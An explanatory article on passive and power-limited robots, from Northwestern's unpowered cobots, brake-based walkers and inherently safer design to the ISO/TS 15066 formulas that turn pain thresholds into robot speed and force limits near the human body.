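# Passive and active robots: giving up a robot's power to keep human control

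## What makes a robot passive, and what control does that leave people?

A passive robot can steer, guide or brake a motion, but a person or gravity has to supply the energy that drives it. An active robot has motors that can start a motion and keep it going. Most robots are active because most of their jobs involve moving something. Many powered machines fall between these extremes because designers have kept them light, slow or weak so that people can work beside them. Across all these designs, a weaker robot can do less harm when its controller (the computer and software that command its motion) goes wrong, but it can also do less work.

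Peshkin and Colgate's *"Cobots" work with people* (1996) describes a very simple passive robot from their group at Northwestern University. A person holds a handle mounted over a single free-rolling wheel. Its one motor steers the wheel, as handlebars steer a bicycle, but doesn't drive it forward. When the person pushes towards an area the software marks as off limits, the motor turns the wheel along the boundary, so the person feels a solid surface, called a virtual wall. A crashed or hijacked computer can point the wheel the wrong way, but it can't make the device move.

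A motorised arm can produce the same wall using joint motors strong enough to hold back both the person's hand and the weight of whatever the arm carries. Motors that strong can also drive the arm into the person if the controller sends the wrong command.

### Force, energy and power

A force is a push or a pull, and its unit is the newton; holding up a one-kilogram bag takes about ten. Energy, in joules, is force multiplied by the distance over which it pushes. Power is energy per second, in watts. A moving body carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed, so 10 kg moving at 1 m/s carries

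½ × 10 × 1² = 5 joules,

roughly what a half-kilogram hammer has picked up after falling one metre. Doubling the mass doubles the figure to 10 joules. Doubling the speed quadruples it to 20, which is why slowing a robot down buys more safety than lightening it by the same proportion.

Those 5 joules are the energy of a single blow. An unpowered guide on a level floor has little more to deliver, because the person supplied that energy and nothing adds to it. A motor rated at 100 watts, however, can deliver up to another 100 joules every second for as long as the thing in its path gives way, and it can keep squeezing after the motion stalls. A hand caught between a slow powered arm and a table may therefore be worse off than a hand bumped by a faster, unpowered mass that then moves away.

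### Three meanings of "passive"

In the oldest and plainest sense of "passive", a robot's hardware has no motive power. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the basic international standard on machine safety, defines a machine as having a drive other than directly applied human or animal effort. A guide with no motor would fall outside that definition. Peshkin and Colgate's device is a borderline case because it has a motor that only steers.

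Control engineers use *passivity* in a different sense. They call a system passive if it can give out no more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has received since. A robot with active, motorised hardware can still be passive in this sense if its software tracks the energy flowing in and out and limits the output accordingly.

In everyday speech, a passive robot waits for someone to tell it what to do. It has little initiative, which is how far a robot selects and starts actions without a request. Initiative has no fixed link to strength, so knowing that a robot acts only on request doesn't help anyone judge how hard it can hit. A large factory robot that stands still until an operator presses a button has little initiative but a great deal of power. Peshkin and Colgate's guide has no motive power, yet its software continually adjusts the wheel without anyone asking.

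### Four parts of human control

Control also has several parts, which people tend to confuse. A person may be able to start a robot's motion, keep it from starting otherwise, steer it, resist it with their own muscles, or stop it. A robot can allow some of these without allowing the others.

| Machine | Starting | Steering | Resisting | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpowered guide | Only a person's push, or a slope, sets it moving | Shared: the person pushes and the software redirects | Easy, since it adds no push; a virtual wall still blocks the way | The person stops pushing and absorbs the momentum |
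| Force-limited arm | The program or the person | The program; on some arms also the person's hand | Possible while the force stays low | A stop button, or on some arms a firm push |
| Fenced industrial robot | The program, once the gate is shut | The program | Hopeless | The emergency stop, or opening the gate |
| Balancing humanoid | The program, which must keep correcting the posture even at rest | The program, following commands | Partial: a shove may topple it | Cutting the power makes it fall |

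Nobody can hold back the fenced robot by hand, but people have several ways to stop it. In ISO's draft, opening an interlocked gate while the hazardous parts are running sends a command that brings the machine to a safe state (the condition that designers choose for it when something goes wrong), and an emergency stop must take only a single human action. A hold-to-run control goes further, because the machine runs only while someone keeps the control pressed. This lets a person control both starting and stopping without making the machine weaker.

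The table doesn't show which of these powers people keep when something fails. An interlocked gate works through the machine's control system, so the person's power to stop the robot depends on that system working. Resisting by hand depends only on the person's arm, provided the motors really are weak. With the unpowered guide, the person can still start and stop the motion whatever fault the computer has, but a bad program can steer the wheel along the wrong line. That may be a nuisance for someone moving a car door into place, but it is more serious for a surgeon guiding a cut, where the line matters most.

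### The argument for a weaker body

The case for giving up a robot's power rests on a short chain of claims.

1. **Energy.** A machine that injures someone by contact must put energy into that person's body.
2. **Failure.** Any controller will sometimes command the wrong thing, because of a hardware fault, a programming error, an attack, or an aim that somebody specified badly.
3. **Body.** A limit that lies in the machine's body, such as a small motor or no motor, still holds when the controller fails.
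4. **Cap.** A weaker body therefore puts a ceiling on the harm, whatever the controller does.
5. **Price.** The same ceiling limits the work.

The premise about energy comes from public health. *Injury*, a reference page from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives a definition from the group that maintains the international classification of external causes of injury. The group defines injury as damage to the body from acute exposure to energy in amounts or at rates beyond what the body can tolerate. The energy may be mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or radiant. The definition also includes injuries from a lack of air, water or warmth, as in strangulation, drowning and freezing.

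The failure premise can be met in many ways. ISO's draft lists several ways a machine can start unexpectedly, including a control system failure, an ill-timed command and the return of power after an interruption. It also treats a cybersecurity breach as a possible trigger for hazardous events, but says that a breach introduces no new hazards. This fits the argument, because an attacker who takes over a robot can misuse the energy it already has but can't give it more. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by the consultancy IBF Solutions, reports that the drafts also add "unintended self-developing behaviour" of AI to the machine states that a designer has to consider.

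Powered robots have injured people. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. The total does not separate accidents that began in a controller from those that began with a person in the wrong place.

*Design Considerations and Robustness to Parameter Uncertainty in Wire-Wrapped Cam Mechanisms* (Johnston, Orekhov and Simaan, 2023) discusses a robot arm meant to take over heavy forces from a maintenance worker standing next to it. The paper argues for motors with as little power as possible, mainly because small motors still protect the worker if the control system fails catastrophically. But heavy equipment and long reach call for large motors. The design therefore uses springs and cams to carry the arm's own weight, so the motors don't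 have to. This reduces how much small motors limit the arm, but it doesn't remove the limit, because something still has to lift the load.

Each premise has its critics. One common objection is that a weak robot can still cause serious injury with a sharp tool, so limiting its energy does not necessarily limit the harm it can do. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes supporting evidence from German Aerospace Center tests in which a lightweight arm carried tools such as screwdrivers, knives and needles. With collision detection off, the tools went deep into soft tissue. A sharp point concentrates a small force on a tiny area, so any limit on harm has to account for the tool as well as the motor.

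Another objection to the energy premise is that the energy injuring someone may not come from the robot. A weak robot can open a gas valve, release a load that a crane has lifted, or block a door during a fire. The premise is still correct as physics, but limiting the power of the robot's motors does not prevent them from setting off greater harm.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a strong robot that almost never fails may carry less risk than a weaker one that fails often. Manufacturers with good control systems may therefore argue that strength isn't a problem if the controller is reliable enough. But the probability of harm is hard to know. Attacks and badly specified aims don't occur at a steady rate as worn bearings do, and ISO's draft warns designers not to infer a low risk from the absence of past accidents. The manufacturers' argument is stronger for a machine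 with a long record in a fixed task than for a new controller in a new place.

Some robots are weak only because their software limits them. For these robots, the objection to the body premise succeeds. If the motors could push five times harder but a number in a file prevents it, a fault or attack that corrupts the controller may also remove the limit.

The argument for giving up some of a robot's power to keep human control assumes that the only loss is output. But a robot too weak to take a load leaves it with the worker, who can be injured by it. Johnston and colleagues cite US labour statistics for 2015 in which musculoskeletal disorders, the strains and herniated discs that come from heavy or repetitive effort, made up 31% of all cases that kept people off work. No general principle can settle whether these injuries outweigh those a more powerful robot could cause, so someone has to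 count both for each task.

### Removing the hazard before guarding against it

Engineers had the same argument earlier about chemicals. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough in England, and Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, contributed to a government inquiry into its wider implications. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he concluded that the blast was so large because the process was inefficient and the plant therefore held a huge stock of dangerous material. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* explains that only a little of the raw material reacted on each pass, so the rest kept circulating, under pressure and above its normal boiling point. When such a liquid leaks, it turns to vapour and spray.

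Kletz asked whether the plant needed so much material in the first place, when the usual response would have been to add alarms and valves. He made the argument in a 1977 lecture and an article the following year, under the title "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and the approach became known as inherently safer design. His methods include using less of a hazardous substance, using a safer one, and limiting the energy available. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* also recommends minimising both energy and chemicals. In a robot, the equivalents of the dangerous material are mass, speed and motor power.

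In CEP (2012), a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, process safety specialist Dennis Hendershot sorts safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural ones. These categories fit robots fairly well. Leaving out the drive motors, or fitting small ones, is an inherent measure. Padding on the arm is passive in the chemical engineers' sense, because it works without any device having to act. Collision detection is active, and a rule that workers keep their distance is procedural. Kletz insisted that passive safety differs from inherent safety, because fire insulation needs no one to switch it on but can still fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The same can happen to a robot's padding.

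Machine safety standards turn this preference into a fixed order. ISO 12100 requires designers to start with inherently safe design, add guards and protective devices where that isn't enough, and use instructions and warnings for any remaining risk. Inherently safe design includes physical measures such as keeping the actuating force low and limiting the mass or speed of moving parts, which limits their kinetic energy. The reason for this order has hardly changed since ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), which explained that measures inherent in a machine are likely to remain effective, whereas even good safeguards may fail or people may defeat them, and users may ignore instructions.

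The 2010 edition of the standard still applies. ISO's members voted down the second draft of its replacement late in 2025. In its notice *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body DIN invited comments on a further draft until 14 September 2026. IBF Solutions reports that the figure showing the three steps carries over unchanged. The dispute is over other matters, such as guards for transmission parts and the meaning of "tolerable risk".

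Designers can follow this principle without making every robot as weak as possible. Hendershot's example in CEP is gasoline, which is both useful and dangerous because it burns. A robot's lifting strength is likewise both useful and dangerous. Kletz complained that designers had accepted whatever inventory a design called for without thinking about it. He asked them to deliberately aim for a low one, but he did not want to ban large ones. A robot designer who took this advice would work out what the task needs before choosing the motors, and would not give an arm that passes instruments to a surgeon motors that could lift an engine.

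## How can a robot that cannot move itself be useful?

Some jobs need very little strength from a robot, because the hard part is steering. In 1995 Peshkin and Colgate began studying workers at a General Motors pickup plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, who were fitting dashboards and heating units into cabs on a moving line. Easing bulky parts into tight spaces at odd angles left workers tired and with back pain, according to Northwestern Engineering's *20 Years Later* (2016). The plant's robots stood behind fences and couldn't help. *Cobots* (Wannasuphoprasit, Akella and colleagues, 1998) explains that hoists and balancing arms could hold up a part's weight, but a worker still had to start it moving, turn it and stop it.

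Peshkin and Colgate therefore built a machine that steers while the worker pushes it. Their laboratory called it a cobot, short for collaborative robot.

### The one-wheeled cobot

The simplest cobot is a single-wheeled guide nicknamed the Unicycle. The steering motor and a force sensor sit between its handle and its wheel, which comes from an in-line skate. The sensor measures how hard and in which direction the person pushes. A set of rails keeps the device upright and tracks its position. The steering shaft stands directly above the point where the wheel touches the table, so the motor can swivel the wheel without moving the handle. If the wheel trailed behind the shaft, as on a shopping trolley, swivelling it would nudge the handle sideways.

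A wheel rolls only forwards and backwards, so the software has to make the handle feel free. Away from any boundary it runs in what Peshkin and Colgate call virtual caster mode. The sensor picks out the part of the person's push that lies at right angles to the wheel, and the motor turns the wheel towards the push until that sideways part disappears. Peshkin, Colgate and colleagues (2001), in *Cobot Architecture*, give the rule for how fast to turn it:

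steering rate = sideways force ÷ (mass × rolling speed).

The rule comes from ordinary mechanics. A moving object's sideways acceleration equals its speed times its turning rate. For a free object, it also equals the sideways force divided by the object's mass. Setting the two equal gives the rule, so the handle curves as a free object of that mass would.

When a 50 kg mass is rolling at 0.5 m/s, a sideways push of 10 newtons turns the wheel by 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, each second. At a tenth of that speed, the same push requires ten times the steering rate. At a standstill the required rate is infinite, which no motor can supply, so a person who stops and then pushes in a new direction feels a hesitation while the wheel turns. The inventors found that above a few centimetres per second, the handle responds much the same in every direction.

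When the handle reaches a boundary defined in the software, the device switches to virtual wall mode. The motor turns the wheel parallel to the boundary and keeps it parallel as the person moves. If the boundary curves, the steering rate is the rolling speed divided by the radius of the curve. Pushing harder into the wall has no effect, but the software keeps reading the force sensor and returns to caster mode as soon as the person pulls away. Peshkin and Colgate report that the illusion of a hard, frictionless surface is convincing.

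An ordinary robot arm can move in many directions, so its motors have to push back to simulate a wall. A cobot can move only along one line at any moment, and its software has to steer it to simulate free movement. If the Unicycle's steering motor fails, the person can therefore still roll the handle back and forth along one line.

### Why the wall needs no motor power

The power a force delivers is the force times the speed times the cosine of the angle between the force and the motion. A virtual wall pushes at right angles to motion along it, and the cosine of 90 degrees is zero, so the wall delivers no power however hard the person leans on it. The floor supplies the force through the wheel, which only has to hold without skidding or breaking. Peshkin and colleagues report walls that withstand well over 100 pounds (about 450 newtons).

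A motorised wall needs strong joint motors to do the same job, and its controller must react to every small intrusion. If the designer makes the wall too hard, it becomes unstable.

Peshkin and colleagues give an example with a 150 kg load moving at 2 m/s through a right-angle bend of 30 cm radius. The sideways force needed is

150 × 2² ÷ 0.3 = 2,000 newtons.

Multiplying by the speed gives 4,000 watts, the size of motor the inventors say a motorised wall would need. The motors must handle power even though the load leaves the bend with the same kinetic energy it had on entering, because with one motor per rail, one has to slow the load along the first rail while the other speeds it up along the second. On a smooth quarter-circle, neither would handle more than 2,000 watts at any moment, so the inventors' figure is generous. Even 2,000 watts is a lot of power to put beside a worker when a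 steered wheel can do the same job with a small motor that never drives the load.

### Brakes, clutches and springs

Another way to build a passive robot is to use brakes. Hirata's *Mobility Assistance Robots Controlled by Servo Brakes* describes the RT Walker, a walking frame with two free casters and two rear wheels. Each rear wheel has a brake whose force is almost proportional to the electric current. A laser range finder detects obstacles, and tilt sensors measure the slope. When the user pushes the walker forwards, braking the left wheel harder turns it left, and braking both wheels slows it down. The walker uses little electricity, and it needs no force sensor because the user's push moves it directly.

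Hirata calls such machines intrinsically safe because they cannot move unintentionally under their own power. On a slope, though, gravity can still move them. The RT Walker's brakes can hold it back on the way down, but they need current to grip, so a flat battery would leave the walker free to roll.

Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Life-Size Safer Haptic Environment* describes a brake-controlled haptic device, which lets someone feel objects that exist only in a computer. Motorised haptic devices are usually small because a large one could strike or overpower its user. The Carnegie Mellon device has a handle on an arm that swings up and down and from side to side, and slides in and out by up to a metre. A magnetic brake on each of these three motions lets the arm resist a push of up to 222 newtons. Even if the power, hardware or software fails, the device can't move with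 more kinetic energy than the user puts into each movement.

A brake's force always opposes motion, so the power it delivers is zero or negative. A brake can slow a movement or hold something still, but it can't start a movement, lift a load or push a hand back out of a forbidden area.

Brakes also work poorly for virtual walls that run at an angle to the robot's rails. Suppose a handle rides on two crossed rails, each with a brake, and a user pushes it along the first rail into a diagonal virtual wall. A solid, slippery wall would deflect the handle partly along the second rail, but the second brake can't start that movement, so the handle sticks. Peshkin and colleagues note that designers can rapidly alternate between locking and releasing the brakes, but the handle then follows a jagged, sawtooth path. Partial braking wastes the user's effort, so sliding along the wall is harder than moving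 freely. They conclude that a wall made by brakes may serve as a boundary to stay away from, but that nobody would choose to slide a load along it. This limitation matters less for a walking frame that must stay away from a staircase than for a dashboard that must be guided into a cab.

Delnondedieu and Troccaz presented PADyC, a "passive arm with dynamic constraints", at a medical robotics conference in 1995. Each joint has two one-way clutches, and small motors set the speed at which each clutch engages. The person moves the arm, and the clutches keep each joint's speed between an upper and a lower limit. As the tool nears a virtual wall, the controller lowers the tool's maximum speed towards it, to zero at the wall itself. Peshkin and colleagues report that the arm becomes rougher and harder to move as it approaches a surface.

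Peshkin and Colgate had worked with passive hardware before the cobot. With Ambarish Goswami they designed a robot wrist made of springs, dampers and hydraulic cylinders. Goswami, Peshkin and Colgate (1990), in *Passive Robotics*, invite the reader to think of this wrist as a mechanical computer. It "computes" a motion in response to each force on it, and an engineer can program it by changing the settings of its parts. Goswami and Peshkin (1993), in *Mechanical computation for passive force control*, write the response as

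v = v₀ + A f.

Here v₀ is the velocity the robot arm gives a part before the part touches anything, and f is the force when the part meets its mating piece slightly out of line. A is a table of numbers, fixed by the hardware, that converts the force into a corrective motion. The wrist was passive, but it was carried by an active arm. The cobot took the passive approach further by removing the drive motors and letting a computer control the hardware's setting.

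### Taking the door off a car

One wheel can guide a load's position but not which way it faces. To guide both, the Northwestern group built Scooter, a tricycle with three steerable wheels and no drive motor. The computer keeps the three axles pointing at a common centre, so Scooter can move only by turning about that centre. The computer can also brake Scooter by misaligning the wheels so that they can't roll. The person controls Scooter's speed and the computer controls its direction, except in caster mode, when the direction follows the person's push.

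General Motors built a rugged cobot to take doors off newly painted car bodies, a job in which a wrong movement scratches the paint. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues describe the working cycle. The operator pushes the cobot towards the car while it turns to the correct angle, 63 degrees for the test vehicle. Rollers touch the side of the car to measure its position. The operator presses one button to grip the door and another to lift it off its hinges. The cobot then follows a path away from the bodywork, after which the operator steers freely to the drop-off point.

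The loaded machine had a mass of more than 136 kg, yet operators could typically start it moving with less than 25 newtons, about the force needed to hold up a 2.5 kg bag. However, such a light push accelerates the machine slowly. Even without friction, a steady 25 newtons takes more than five seconds to bring 136 kg up to 1 m/s. A separate gripping module raised the door at the press of a button, so only the movement across the floor was passive.

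### A faulty computer and a moving load

Peshkin and Colgate say that no amount of "malevolent steering" could make the Unicycle move by itself, which is true on a level surface. *Cobots for the assembly line* (Paula, 1997) makes the stronger claim that the Unicycle could not hurt its operator, because all its kinetic energy came from the operator's push.

That conclusion doesn't follow once the load is heavy. A cobot and its load with a combined mass of 200 kg, moving at 1 m/s, carry

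½ × 200 × 1² = 100 joules.

A person who pushes a load with a gentle force of 25 newtons over four metres can give it 100 joules of energy. If the load then hits someone and stops within 5 cm, the average force is 2,000 newtons, eighty times the original push. Having no drive motor limits the system's energy to what people and slopes have put in, but it doesn't limit how suddenly the load releases that energy or whom it hits.

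A faulty or hijacked computer could turn the machine towards a colleague while the person at the handle is pushing towards an empty rack. Turning 200 kg at 1 m/s around a curve with a radius of half a metre puts a sideways force of 400 newtons on the wheels. This is less than the inventors report for the wall of their one-wheeled prototype.

The person can't easily prevent this. Pushing sideways doesn't work because the wheels resist it as firmly as any virtual wall, and if the person lets go, the load keeps rolling. The person can pull backwards if they notice in time, but stopping the load within half a metre takes about 200 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 20 kg. Scooter's brake depends on the same computer that has just failed. A program that misaligned the wheels without warning could also stop the load abruptly, causing the person to walk into the handle.

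One of the cobot's more helpful features could make this worse. The designer can set the mass in the steering rule lower than the real mass. The load then turns as if it were light, although it is still just as hard to start and stop. Peshkin and colleagues call the sensation "strange but not unpleasant". Easier turning spares the back and arms, but a user who judges the load by how easily it turns will underestimate how badly it would injure someone's leg if it hit them.

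Designers can reduce the danger from a moving load by keeping it light and slow, or by adding a brake that the person works directly by hand. Even without those measures, a passive cobot can't keep driving into whatever it hits the way a motorised machine could. People have good reason to trust an unpowered cobot when it is standing still, because it can't move by itself, but they still need to check the mass and speed of a moving load.

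### Is guidance worth more than strength?

The inventors argued that guidance often helps a worker's body more than added power would. Peshkin and Colgate (1999), in *Cobots*, reason that people push a load forwards mainly with the large muscles of the lower body, but turn and steady it with the muscles of the back and upper body, which are more easily injured. A virtual wall takes over the turning and steadying. The inventors compare it to a ruler, which adds no strength to the pencil but lets most people draw a straight line faster and better than they could freehand.

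Sørensen, Liu and colleagues (2000), in *Experiments in Ergonomic Robot-Guided Manipulation*, tested part of this reasoning. Their model gives each push a cost, which adds up over the whole movement:

cost = ∫ (w₁ × sideways force² + w₂ × forward force²) dt.

The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how awkward each kind of force is for the person. If both are equally awkward, the best guide between two points is a straight line. As sideways force becomes more awkward, the best guide bends so that the person can push closer to straight ahead while the guide redirects the load.

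The experiment used a 65 kg trolley on a fixed overhead rail, which gave a more rigid guide than a cobot. Volunteers pushed it 1.83 metres in about two seconds and then pulled it back, with the rail running either straight ahead or up to 45 degrees to the side. The paper reports results for one 20-year-old woman, which it describes as representative. Her sideways force didn't rise significantly as the rail became more oblique. She kept pushing forwards and let the rail guide the trolley sideways, as the model predicts for someone who finds sideways forces demanding. The paper describes its findings as preliminary.

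Boy, Burdet and colleagues (2003), in *Motion Guidance Experiments with Scooter Cobot*, studied seven people using Scooter. Guided movements were faster and smoother than free ones, took less effort and needed less back-and-forth correction. People had to relearn free movement for each new task, but guided movements were at their best from the first attempt. General Motors' door remover also seemed likely to improve comfort, speed and quality, though in 1998 Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues were still trying to measure the gains.

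These results support the claim that guidance helps, but not the stronger claim that it helps more than strength, which Peshkin and Colgate presented as a belief in 1999. Both experiments compared guided pushing with other pushing, and neither included a powered assistant. Seven people and one volunteer whose results were published are also a small basis for predicting back injuries, which build up over years of work.

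Guidance can also be useful without passive hardware. In *Evaluation of the Collaborative Wheelchair Assistant System* (2007), people set the speed of a robotic wheelchair while its software kept it on a path. As with Scooter, users drove well from the first trial. This suggests that the benefit comes from dividing control between person and machine, and that leaving out the motor makes a robot safer.

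### Why the inventors added motors

A guide that only redirects motion can't overcome friction or lift anything. In their slides *Cobots*, Peshkin, Colgate and Wannasuphoprasit (1999) list guidance and power assistance as separate kinds of help and call power "necessary to counteract gravity". Friction was the more immediate problem for a cobot that the group's company built for Ford. It ran on overhead rails because factories can rarely spare a large clear floor for a wheel to roll on, and its belts and rails were hard to push.

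The Ford cobot needed a substitute for the wheel that would work in the air. A wheel at a given steering angle fixes the ratio between sideways and forward speed. The group built a transmission that similarly fixes the ratio between the speeds of two turning shafts, by pressing rollers against a ball and steering some of them. Two of these transmissions connect the Ford cobot's movements to one short belt. The belt can move the load only in the direction that the transmissions currently allow, and a single 200-watt motor on the belt helps the person move it in that direction.

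The powered cobot's motor made it considerably easier to accelerate a 150 kg load to 2 m/s. Peshkin and colleagues add that, for safety, nobody would want a motor stronger than a person. But at that speed the load carries 300 joules, which a 200-watt motor can supply in a second and a half if friction is small. In the inventors' simplest scheme, the motor's effort is proportional to the force measured by a sensor in the handle. If the sensor sticks and keeps registering a push, the machine can drive off with nobody touching it. The first cobots could not do this because they had no drive motor, whereas the powered version relies on a small motor to limit the consequences.

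Hirata made a similar compromise with a pedal-driven wheelchair. Its motors normally act as brakes and charge a battery as they slow the chair. On a steep climb, they use that battery to help a rider who can't pedal up the slope alone. Hirata still describes the chair's behaviour as passive because it responds to the rider's effort. But the hardware is no longer passive, because a motor with a charged battery can start the wheels turning if the controller fails.

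### How "cobot" came to mean a motorised arm

The inventors first called their device a "programmable constraint machine" and offered $50 to anyone in the laboratory who could find a friendlier name. Brent Gillespie, a postdoctoral researcher, won with "cobot". Colgate told Canadian Business (1997) that cobots "simply can't move on their own", though later models had limited motive power. Stanley Works eventually acquired the inventors' company, Cobotics. Northwestern Engineering reports that by 2016 "cobot" had become a general term for any collaborative robot.

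That general use covers arms with a motor at every joint. Gardner Web's *Collaborative Robots* describes machines that stop before they strike a person and are weak and slow enough that a strike should do negligible harm. Such an arm starts and drives its own motion, so its safety depends on limiting its force and speed, and the inventors' guarantee about malevolent steering doesn't apply to it. Colgate also predicted in 1997 that cobots would never replace people. That was a safe prediction about machines that need someone to push them, but a motorised arm can work with nobody present.

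## How strong and fast may a powered robot be near people?

An arm with a motor at every joint can hit someone without anybody pushing it, so its designers need to know how hard a blow people can take. ISO published figures for this in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The speed it permits depends on the robot's mass, which part of the body the robot might hit, and whether that part can move out of the way.

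*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's four ways for robots to work near people. A robot can stop while a person is in its area, let a person guide it by hand, or slow down as a person comes closer (speed and separation monitoring). In the fourth mode, power and force limiting, the robot may touch people while it works, as long as force, pressure and speed stay below set limits.

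### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, rebuild the specification's speed limit from ordinary mechanics. They treat the robot and the part of the body it hits as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the body's soft tissue, which pushes back harder the further the robot presses in. The calculation needs five quantities:

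- **m_R** is the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of the impact.
- **m_H** is the effective mass of the body part.
- **k** is the stiffness of the spring, in newtons per metre.
- **F** is the largest force that the body part may receive.
- **v** is the robot's speed towards the body part just before they touch.

After first contact the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The spring is at its tightest when both move at the same speed. Since the total momentum stays constant, that speed is

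m_R × v ÷ (m_R + m_H).

A 3 kg robot that hits a 1 kg body part at 1 m/s has therefore slowed to 0.75 m/s at the moment of greatest compression. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the difference has gone into the spring:

energy in the spring = ½ × [m_R × m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H)] × v².

In the example, 0.375 of the robot's 1.5 joules go into the spring. A spring under a force F stores F² ÷ 2k, so setting the two expressions equal and solving for the speed gives the limit:

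maximum speed = (F ÷ √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

ISO/TS 15066 derives the same formula by assuming that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart, which is only partly true of real collisions. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any bounce.

The values of F come from experiments on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers supplied more measurements. Pain normally starts well before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should have some margin of safety.

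Those measurements apply to slow, sustained pressing (quasi-static contact). People tolerate more force if it lasts only a moment, so for contact shorter than half a second (transient contact), the specification doubles the permitted force, except on the face, skull and forehead.

### Why a lighter robot gains more against the chest

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce the specification's values for each part of the body. The chest may receive 140 newtons, and it has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The forearm may receive 160 newtons, with a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of only 2 kg. For a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg, the limit against the chest is

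(140 ÷ √25,000) × √(1/4 + 1/40) = 0.46 m/s.

The table gives the same calculation for a heavier robot and for the forearm. All its figures use the slow-contact force limits. The rows for a trapped body part assume the part can't move.

| Body part | 4 kg robot | 20 kg robot | Speed gained by the lighter robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 0.46 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 91% |
| Forearm, free to move | 0.69 m/s | 0.59 m/s | 17% |
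| Chest, trapped | 0.44 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 124% |
| Forearm, trapped | 0.40 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 124% |

The limits are twice as high for a brief blow to a body part that is free to move, so the 4 kg robot could reach 0.93 m/s near a chest and 1.39 m/s near a forearm.

Cutting the robot's effective mass by four-fifths nearly doubles its permitted speed near a chest but raises it by only a sixth near a forearm. A free forearm is so light that it moves away before the flesh absorbs much energy, whether the robot is heavy or light. The chest hardly moves because it has the weight of the trunk behind it, so how hard the blow is depends largely on the robot's mass.

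The 10 kg mass in the opening section, which carried 5 joules at 1 m/s, shows the same difference. If it hits a free forearm, the flesh absorbs about 0.8 joules, which is below the brief-contact limit of 1.3 joules. If it hits the chest, the flesh absorbs 4 joules, which is above the limit there of about 1.6 joules. A robot's kinetic energy alone therefore doesn't determine whether a collision is acceptable.

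### Trapped hands and sharp tools

A forearm with a table behind it can't move away. In the formula this amounts to an infinitely heavy body part, so 1/m_H disappears:

maximum speed when trapped = F ÷ √(k × m_R).

When a robot traps part of the body, all of its kinetic energy goes into the flesh. For the 20 kg robot near a forearm, the speed limit drops from 1.19 m/s for a brief, free blow to 0.18 m/s. A lighter robot also helps much more than it does when the forearm is free, because its speed limit rises by the same 124% whichever part of the body it traps. Cutting the robot arm's mass is therefore more useful for jobs where hands could get caught.

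The formula covers only the first impact, so even an infinitely heavy robot could touch a free forearm at 0.57 m/s under the slow-contact limit. It would then carry the arm along or push the person into whatever stood behind them. Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot keeps most of its energy after the impact and can cause further movement. A motor can also keep squeezing after the robot has stopped, so the robot needs a force limit as well as a speed limit.

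A sharp tool lowers the safe speed because pain depends on pressure, which is force divided by contact area. Zanella and colleagues explain that the specification's force values assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, and that the safe speed is proportional to the area. By that rule, a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre would lower the 4 kg robot's speed limit near a trapped chest from 0.44 m/s to about 0.004 m/s. The spring model is doubtful for a point that can pierce skin, but it shows that no useful speed is safe with a bare blade.

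The same rule would let a robot with two square centimetres of contact move twice as fast. Designers should be cautious about using it this way, because the specification limits force as well as pressure, and a broad pad that lowers the pressure can still exert too much force.

### What ISO changed in 2025

Because safety depends on the tool and the surroundings, ISO changed what it calls collaborative. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the identical British edition of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for installing industrial robots, includes most of ISO/TS 15066 and drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and supporting machinery, can now count as collaborative. The standard's introduction contrasts a small load that can hurt someone, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper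 tissues. Zanella and colleagues link the change to the risk that people who believe a cobot's design makes it safe will neglect other precautions.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition of the standard with the one from 2011. The integrator, the company that installs the robot, must now analyse the force, pressure and type of any contact between the robot's moving parts and the operators. The list of tasks to consider has grown from 10 to 22 and runs from commissioning to disposal. A buyer therefore can't meet the standard just by choosing a weak arm.

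According to Zanella and colleagues, the contact limits carried over unchanged into an annex of the standard. BSI's table of contents marks that annex as informative, so the numbers are guidance, although the binding part of the standard has its own clause on power and force limiting. The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that the public can approach, so its chest limit can't be assumed safe for a child.

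### Weak points in the limits

ISO/TS 15066 states that its values come from a small body of experiments and may change. Zanella and colleagues cite newer studies that test actual collisions, whereas the Mainz researchers pressed slowly. Some of the newer studies distinguish the point where pain begins from the most pain a person can bear, and others measure how the spread of pressure affects pain. Such results could raise some limits and lower others.

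Basing the limits on pain is well justified because researchers know little about when minor injuries begin. Most injury measurements come from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents, which show when a bone breaks but not when a living person bruises.

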